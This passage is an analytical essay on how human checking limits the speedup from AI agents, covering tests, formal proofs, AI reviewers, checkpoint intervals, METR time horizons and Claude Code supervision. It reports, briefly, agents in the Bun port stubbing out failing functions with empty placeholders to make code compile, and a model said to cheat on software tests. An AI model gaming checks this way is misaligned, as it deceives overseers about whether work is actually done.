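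The number of reviewers can also shrink under such pressure. A reviewer for the Linux kernel's memory management stepped down because there were too many poor AI-written patches and too few people to review them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The kernel's rules now let maintainers give patches written with AI tools lower priority, or reject them without a detailed review, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. By November 2026 Torvalds thought the worst of the surge in patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

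Kicinski has also given companies a reason to supply reviewers. He now ranks incoming patches partly by how much the sender's company reviews compared with how much it submits, and patches from a company that submits more than it reviews may wait up to two days longer. But companies can't produce experienced reviewers quickly, and many potential ones leave early. Corbet found that of the 5,424 people who first contributed to the kernel between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one version, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

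## Checks by tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Automation can reduce the 45 minutes of human time spent checking each set of contracts, which hiring more reviewers does not. For example, a program could confirm that every clause quoted in the list appears in the contract, so that a person checks only the doubtful entries. If checking then took 10 minutes, human time would fall from 75 minutes to 40, and the ceiling would rise from 6.4 to 12. With no human checking, the ceiling would be 16, because the person would still spend 30 minutes on the specification.

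Amdahl's law also applies to human time alone. Checking takes 60% of the 75 minutes, so even an instant check would make the human part only 2.5 times as fast. The gain is larger when one specification is used for many sets, because checking then takes almost all of the human time.

| Checking time per set (minutes) | Human time for one set (minutes) | Ceiling, one set | Ceiling, many sets with one specification |
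|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 75 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 12 | 48 |
| 0 | 30 | 16 | none |

Martin Monperrus, who writes about software and AI, offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". His examples include scientific papers, which AI can now write in minutes but reviewers take hours to assess. He concludes that automated papers need automated verification.

But an automated check takes time to build. If the program for the contracts takes five hours to write and saves 35 minutes a set, it only starts to save time overall with the ninth set. It may save more if the agent can run it too, since the agent can then correct a bad list before the person sees it.

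### Why some results are cheap to check

Automation is easiest when checking a result takes much less work than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) called this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in moments. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the more extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

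Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing it again, and some data-processing programs, which take as long to follow as to write. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test. Research mathematics can also be slow to check. OpenAI (2026) attempted ten research-level problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

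How much easier work is to check than to do depends on what the check has to establish. Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of strong asymmetry, since it takes engineers years to build and any layperson can quickly verify that it works. This example is less convincing, because a layperson can't tell whether the site protects private messages or will survive a surge in traffic. In the contracts example, a reviewer can confirm that a listed conflict is real by reading one clause, but has to reread all forty contracts to make sure the list is complete. A 45-minute check can't rule out omissions, although reading a sample of the contracts would give some idea of how common they are.

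Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can check code without reading it. He also argues that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks that have an objective answer and a fast, reliable check that can handle many solutions at once. If he is right, agents will improve most where human checking is already easy, and people will spend a growing share of their remaining time on work that is hard to check.

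### Tests and the port of Bun

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can run thousands of times without taking any human time, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described relying on tests to check a rewrite that was far too large to read. Bun, which he created, is a program for running JavaScript that is downloaded over 22 million times a month. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused memory leaks and occasional crashes. Rust detects many of these mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026, Sumner had Anthropic's model Claude translate all of Bun into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

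Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows. In each one, one copy of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once, at a peak of 1,300 lines a minute. The first complete version didn't run, and one stage of the repairs began with about 16,000 errors from the compiler, which turns Rust code into a form a computer can run. The copies of Claude then turned to Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six kinds of system that Bun supports.

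At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The port added more than a million lines, which would take over 2,500 hours to read. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, which would be 132 hours at 12 hours a day. He estimated that without AI the port would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 5,400 hours, so the speedup in working time was about 40 times. If he had also read 535,496 lines, the speedup would have been less than 4 times.

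Bun suited this method unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so Sumner needed to specify only how to translate it. His tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked for both versions. People had built up the test suite over several years, and the 132 hours don't include that time. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely listed an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well among the conditions for repeating the result. He also put the cost of the AI at $165,000 at list prices. The method isn't unique to Bun, though. Anthropic reported that individual developers there had moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

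Sumner still had to use his own judgement alongside the tests. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, and he had to change their instructions. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and had not been skipped, and tried a number of commands himself. When he found a fault during the port, he usually changed the workflow that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. One such change can prevent the same fault in hundreds of files, so the human time needed to fix faults grows more slowly than the amount of code.

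The new code passed every test, but it could still have faults. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* reports that the team has since completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude, acted on the findings, and expanded its continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail. The findings don't prove that the port made Bun worse, because a faithful translation also copies the original's faults. The merge also did not settle whether the new version was ready for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June, but that by 19 July Bun had not yet put it in a regular release.

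### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Bun's tests were a good standard because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. Most programming tasks also require things that tests don't check, such as code that colleagues can understand and maintain.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check whether a change solves each one. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 of the problems and came from five models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

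Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose work maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

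Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Programs can detect some of these faults, but the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic style checks. The models also got only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025 and improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so the gap may well be smaller now. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included.

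An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much human time such faults take up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed hidden tests. METR's staff examined 15 attempts in detail and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

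METR estimated that the four changes would take 26 minutes each to repair. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per task. Even if specification and checking took no time, these repairs would limit the speedup to about threefold. This figure is rough because it comes from only four changes and from estimates by people who hadn't worked on the projects.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict, because they were written for one particular change rather than for every valid solution. METR found few such cases in its own sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of the 27 problems. When a test wrongly rejects a change, a person still has to spend time finding out whether the code or the test is at fault.

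### Formal proofs

A test checks particular cases, but a formal proof can cover all of them. To check a mathematical result this way, someone writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean. The software then confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement. A theorem in Lean may use a slightly different definition from the one mathematicians intended, or include an extra assumption that makes the problem easy. If its assumptions contradict one another, every conclusion follows from them, so Lean will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof, but it takes an expert. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* also notes that people must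 still assess the assumptions and significance of formally verified results.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but most of the main results had none. The share with a Lean proof was about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026).

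Amdahl's law limits how much expert time these proofs can save. Suppose that each main result takes equally long to check by hand, and that a Lean proof reduces this time to zero. The 58% without a Lean proof still need a full human check, so checking the whole collection becomes at most 1.7 times faster. To speed it up tenfold, OpenAI would have to formalise at least 90% of the results.

Formalising a proof also takes work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's staff helped formalise an earlier set of results. AI may be taking over this step. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that the company claimed in September, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

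The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on that work. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, instead credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

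Outside verification has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

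These reactions are the opinions of a few experts, so we can't estimate an error rate for the collection from them. They suggest that people need time for more than finding mistakes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A Lean proof can show that a result is true without helping anyone understand why, and mathematicians who want to build on the result still have to work out the reason.

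### AI reviewers

Tests and proofs need a precise standard. An AI reviewer can also judge work against a loose one, such as whether code is easy to follow or a summary is fair, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the work meets the standard.

In the Bun port, the reviewing copies of Claude saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One of them found code that asked a library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have kept using memory that no longer belonged to it. The code had compiled and looked plausible. Sumner describes this as one of many bugs the reviewers caught, but we can't tell from the bugs they caught how many they missed.

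Suppose that 20 of every 100 contract lists are bad. An AI reviewer flags 14 of the bad ones and 8 of the 80 good ones. The person reads only the 22 flagged lists, so average checking time falls from 45 minutes to 10, and the speedup ceiling rises to 12. But six bad lists go through unread. The person saves about 58 hours per hundred lists, or nearly ten hours for each missed bad list. If fixing a bad list later takes longer than that, reading every list would have taken less time overall, assuming that the person would have caught all six.

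False alarms matter more as the agents improve. If only five lists in a hundred were bad and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would flag about 13 lists, and more than nine of those would be good. The person would spend most of the checking time on false alarms.

Real measurements are harder to interpret. The one-third catch rate in Anthropic's retrospective test applies only to bugs that human engineers had missed, so the rate for ordinary errors may be quite different. It also doesn't account for false alarms, which can use up much of the time AI review is supposed to save, as the maintainers of Linux's networking code found. The software company that doubled its output reduced human review while AI review spread, but its records don't separate the time AI reviewers saved from the time people saved by checking less carefully.

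An AI reviewer's verdict may need checking too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the company's high-profile results. The reply was that the result was "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Either the manuscript or the review was wrong, and only an expert or a formal proof could settle which.

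A second AI reviewer helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the contracts example, an independent reviewer with the same error rates would reduce the bad lists that go through from six to about two. It would also raise false alarms from 8 to 15, so average checking time would rise from 10 minutes to 15. But if four of the six missed lists contain a misreading of the regulation that both reviewers share, between four and five bad lists would still go through, and the person would have almost as many extra false alarms to read.

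Reviewers that use the same model as the agent are especially likely to share its errors. Sumner hid the agent's reasoning from the reviewers, which prevents them from simply accepting its arguments, but they may still misunderstand the same clause the agent did. Tests written by the agent have a similar weakness, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can test for the wrong behaviour, and its code will pass. Bun's tests were largely free of this problem because they existed before the port began, and the tests in METR's studies came from the projects' own developers.

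## Task size and the interval between checks

Amdahl's law treats the serial part of a job as fixed, but people who delegate work can partly control it by deciding how much an agent does before the next human checkpoint. The person with forty contracts could check the list once at the end, after every ten contracts, or after each one.

Task size, the amount of agent work between human checkpoints, can be too small or too large. Each check takes some time even when there is little to review, because the person has to remember the task and find the right files. Small tasks repeat this setup time often. A large task gives the agent more opportunities to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil hours of later work.

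### Young's checkpoint interval

People who run large computers have the same problem. A program that runs for days may well crash before it finishes, so engineers make it save its state periodically, at checkpoints, and after a crash it restarts from the last one. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how often to save.

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation. Let w be the minutes of work between checks, c the minutes each check takes, and e the number of errors per minute of work. The checks add c/w minutes to each minute of work. An error strikes halfway through an interval on average, so it wastes w/2 minutes, and errors add ew/2. The total time lost per minute of work is

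c/w + ew/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

w = √(2c/e)

If a check takes 10 minutes and an error occurs once per 1,000 minutes, the best interval is 141 minutes. Young's example was a computer centre whose jobs failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time. Saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

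Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens, which is reasonable for a crash. But an agent that misreads a clause carries on working, and the mistake comes to light only when the person reads the list. The whole interval is then wasted instead of half of it, so the loss becomes c/w + ew and the best interval is

w = √(c/e)

With the same numbers, that is 100 minutes. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues derive this version for "silent errors", which corrupt a program's data without stopping it.

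| Interval (minutes) | Time lost, errors noticed at once | Time lost, errors found at the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41% | 43% |
| 50 | 23% | 25% |
| 100 | 15% | 20% |
| 141 | 14% | 21% |
| 200 | 15% | 25% |
| 400 | 23% | 43% |

Any interval between 50 and 200 minutes keeps the loss at or below 25% in both columns, so the exact choice matters little. The best interval would only double if agents made a quarter as many errors.

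Agents make both kinds of error. For a mixture, *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) gives an interval between the two results. If half the errors are noticeable at once and half are silent, the interval is 115 minutes. All these formulas are approximations that work only if a check is short compared with the time between errors. In the silent case here, the formula gives 100 minutes, while the exact answer is 95.

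Some errors surface on their own after a delay, as when a colleague tries to use the list. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) showed that Young's formula still holds for these errors, because the delay adds the same loss per error whatever the interval. But Benoit and colleagues point out that nobody knows when such an error began, so nobody can tell which saved version is still sound without checking it.

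Automated checks between the human ones make silent errors more like crashes by exposing them sooner. With two perfect, instant automated checks in each interval, the best interval between human checks rises from 100 minutes to 122. As the number of automated checks grows, it approaches 141 minutes.

### Saving the person's time

The intervals given so far minimise elapsed time for an agent that stops during each check, but an agent can often start on the next task while the person reads. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a version of Young's formula for computers that keep calculating while they save. If the computers run at half speed while saving, the best interval falls from 141 minutes to 100, and if saving doesn't slow them at all, the formula's best choice is to save continuously. Continuous checking would be a terrible choice for human checks because, although the agent would lose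 no time, the person would do nothing except check.

It therefore makes more sense to minimise the person's time. Suppose the person returns a rejected task to the agent until an attempt succeeds. If errors occur at a constant rate, the probability of getting through w minutes without one is exp(−ew), where exp is the exponential function. That is the acceptance rate, so the agent needs exp(ew) attempts on average, and each one takes the person c minutes to check. For each minute of accepted work,

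human time = c × exp(ew) / w

The person's time is smallest when w = 1/e, which happens at a task size of 1,000 minutes in the example. The person would then accept only 37% of the results. The length of a check, c, doesn't affect the best task size, because doubling c doubles the person's time at every size.

But checking 1,000 minutes of work usually takes longer than checking 50. If a check takes 10 minutes plus 0.1 minutes per minute of agent work, the best size drops to about 270 minutes, with 76% accepted. The table shows the time needed per 1,000 minutes of accepted agent work. The last column is for one agent that waits during each 10-minute check.

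| Task size (minutes) | Accepted | Human time, every check 10 minutes | Human time, checks grow with the task | Elapsed time, every check 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 210 | 315 | 1,262 |
| 100 | 90% | 111 | 221 | 1,216 |
| 270 | 76% | 49 | 180 | 1,358 |
| 500 | 61% | 33 | 198 | 1,682 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27 | 299 | 2,745 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 37 | 776 | 7,426 |

If every check takes 10 minutes, going from 100-minute tasks to 1,000-minute tasks cuts the person's checking time by three-quarters. But the work takes more than twice as long to arrive, and agents throw away about 1,700 minutes of work for every 1,000 that the person accepts. That may be a good trade if agents are cheap to run and nobody is waiting for the work.

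The saving is much smaller if checks grow with the task. Lengthening tasks from 100 minutes to the best size, 270 minutes, reduces human time by only 19%. In the contracts example, an agent works four times as fast as the person, so 1,000 minutes of agent work replace 4,000 minutes of solo work. If we ignore specification time, the longer tasks raise the speedup in working time from 18 to 22. With constant 10-minute checks and 1,000-minute tasks, it would be 147. How checking time grows therefore matters far more to the person than the choice of task size.

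The best task size also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the person redoes rejected work by hand, as in the earlier acceptance-rate formula, each minute of rejected agent work takes them four minutes. With 10-minute checks, the best task size is then only about 50 minutes. Low acceptance rates are tolerable only if the agent can do the repairs.

### Ord's half-life model and METR's time horizons

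These results assume that the error rate stays constant throughout a task. METR's measurements can be used to test this. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It fits a curve to the agents' success rates at different lengths. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

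Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate explained METR's early results reasonably well. Under this model, the 50% time horizon works like a radioactive half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long as its half-life.

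Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented the model as a rough approximation for one set of tasks and did not formally compare its fit with that of METR's curve.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, about one-eleventh as long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two estimates, gives a success rate of about 66% at 93 minutes,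 so someone who relied on the half-life would see about a third of such tasks fail instead of the expected fifth.

Ord changed his mind after another researcher fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) explains that the formula adds a parameter k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls during a task. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

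If agents really become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, larger tasks are better than the formulas imply, because every new task starts with the riskiest part. Similarly, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that checkpoint intervals should get longer over time on computers whose failure rate falls.

But the same curve can also arise without a falling failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose agents have a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 600 minutes on the other half. They succeed 80% of the time at 14 minutes and 50% of the time at 73 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no one can tell from curves like METR's which explanation is right. Such curves are even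 compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

Zhao tried to separate these explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is about the same as the chance that a single run of a task twice as long succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the matching single task is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long. For the most capable models in METR's data, the matching task was typically 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

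That suggests a rising failure rate, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhao compared only runs started at different times, the result was statistically clear for all five of the most capable models in METR's original data and for three of five in its enlarged collection. When Zhao excluded tasks in the enlarged collection whose human completion times were only estimated, the result was not clear for any of ten models. There was no convincing evidence of a falling rate for any model. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that difficulty per minute doesn't change with task length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time people need. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

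Differences between tasks probably matter more than the average curve when choosing a task size. An agent can go longer between checks on work it does reliably but needs earlier checks on unfamiliar work. Repeated attempts also help less than the formula for human time assumes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which agents either always succeeded or always failed at the same task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The "best" size of 1,000 minutes assumes that most attempts fail and are retried, so it is too large if a task that fails once usually fails again.

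### From time horizons to task sizes

METR's estimates have become less precise as agents have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR put Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that the estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat, and that METR considers none of these figures reliable. The Opus 4.6 estimate is therefore the most recent of the three with a usable upper limit, and even that limit is very loose.

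METR measures these 12 hours by how long the work takes a skilled human, so an agent may need much less time. If it worked four times as fast as a person, as in the contracts example, the horizon would be three hours of agent work. With a constant failure rate, the agent would make one error about every 260 minutes on average, instead of every 1,000. If each check took 10 minutes, the intervals that minimize elapsed time would be 72 minutes for errors noticed at once and 51 minutes for errors found at the next check. The success rate on short tasks is probably lower than this calculation assumes, judging by the ratios for other models.

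The horizon may also be shorter in ordinary work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real tasks often involve other people and changing goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a blog post, argues from OpenAI's published data that the tasks the company's agents complete 80% of the time internally are far shorter than METR's results suggest. It also reports that the length of these tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results had predicted. A company's internal tasks may be unusual too, so the safest way to choose a task size is to record how often one's own tasks fail at different lengths.

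### How often people check coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but people could let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

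Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction however users supervised them.

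The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic argues that agents can handle more independence than people give them. Its strongest evidence comes from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded.

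The short median turn is weaker evidence of excessive checking, because many requests are small and a 45-second turn may complete one. Turn length also can't be compared directly with METR's horizons, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it measures how long the AI runs, while the horizons are based on how long a person would take to do the task.

Approving every action looks excessive if the only purpose is to avoid wasted work. Suppose an approval takes ten seconds and catches every error made since the previous approval. With one error per 1,000 minutes, √(c/e) gives an interval of about 13 minutes, and a coding agent can take many actions in that time.

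In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would by default review each action for most subscribers, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. The company claims that, in its tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Figures on how often people approve actions by hand therefore describe an earlier version of the product.

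### Acts that cannot be undone

The formulas treat the work done since the last check as the only loss from a mistake. This is true for a list of contract conflicts, because the person can discard the list and the contracts are unchanged. But if the agent has emailed the list to the suppliers, restarting the task doesn't recall the emails, so a check at the end comes too late however short the task was.

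The check then has to come before the act. Whether it is worth the time depends on the damage it could prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the emails contain a serious mistake, which would take 20 hours to fix. The expected loss is 24 minutes, so a 10-minute check is worthwhile if it catches at least half of these mistakes.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions may add little human time. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But Claude classified the actions without seeing what happened afterwards, and the share would be much higher for an agent whose main job is sending emails or making payments. The agent, or the software around it, also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, but the agent may not know whether one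 exists.

### Choices left to the agent

Larger tasks also leave more decisions to the agent. A person who checks the list after ten contracts may find a kind of clause that the instructions don't cover, and can decide how to treat it before the agent reads the other thirty. If the agent works through all forty first, it has to guess what the person would want.

The person can try to settle such questions in advance, but this takes specification time. Skipping three 10-minute intermediate checks saves no time if the person spends an extra 30 minutes writing rules for clauses that may never appear. The alternative is to give the agent a broader mandate, meaning permission to decide more of these questions itself.

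Unlike the errors in the formulas, a wrong guess may go unnoticed. The agent may apply it consistently to all forty contracts, so the list looks coherent and the person may accept it without realising there was a choice to make. The amount of wasted work is also not closely related to the time since the last check, because one early guess can affect every entry. It therefore makes sense to begin with small tasks and enlarge them once the main choices are settled, as Sumner did in the Bun port.

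Agents can also stop when they reach a choice. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and that another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions use human time where it is needed, which a fixed interval can't do. But they depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

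People disagree about whether the time saved justifies giving agents broader mandates. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It thinks people need to be able to see what an agent is doing and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if people delegate more, but its argument is plausible for reversible work, since someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions may well stop reading them carefully.

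The opposing view is that the risk grows with the agent's independence. Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that, for this reason, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Anthropic's own data give some grounds for concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, where a wrong choice is presumably harder to spot. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the habits of Anthropic's users may not suit law, medicine or finance. Companies may be cautious in any case. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article on METR's result for Mythos Preview, doubted that longer time horizons alone would persuade American firms to hand over control.

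How much human time larger tasks save depends largely on how checking time grows with task size. If checking takes longer as tasks get larger, medium-sized tasks already bring most of the benefit. In the example, a 200-minute task needs 183 minutes of human time per 1,000 minutes of accepted work, compared with 180 at the best size, so there is little reason to give the agent more freedom to save another three minutes. If every check takes 10 minutes regardless of size, going from 200-minute to 1,000-minute tasks cuts human time from 61 minutes to 27. But a 10-minute check of 1,000 minutes of work is unlikely to reveal every choice the agent made. The larger saving is therefore easiest to justify when a reliable test can show whether the result is right and the agent's choices along the way don't matter.
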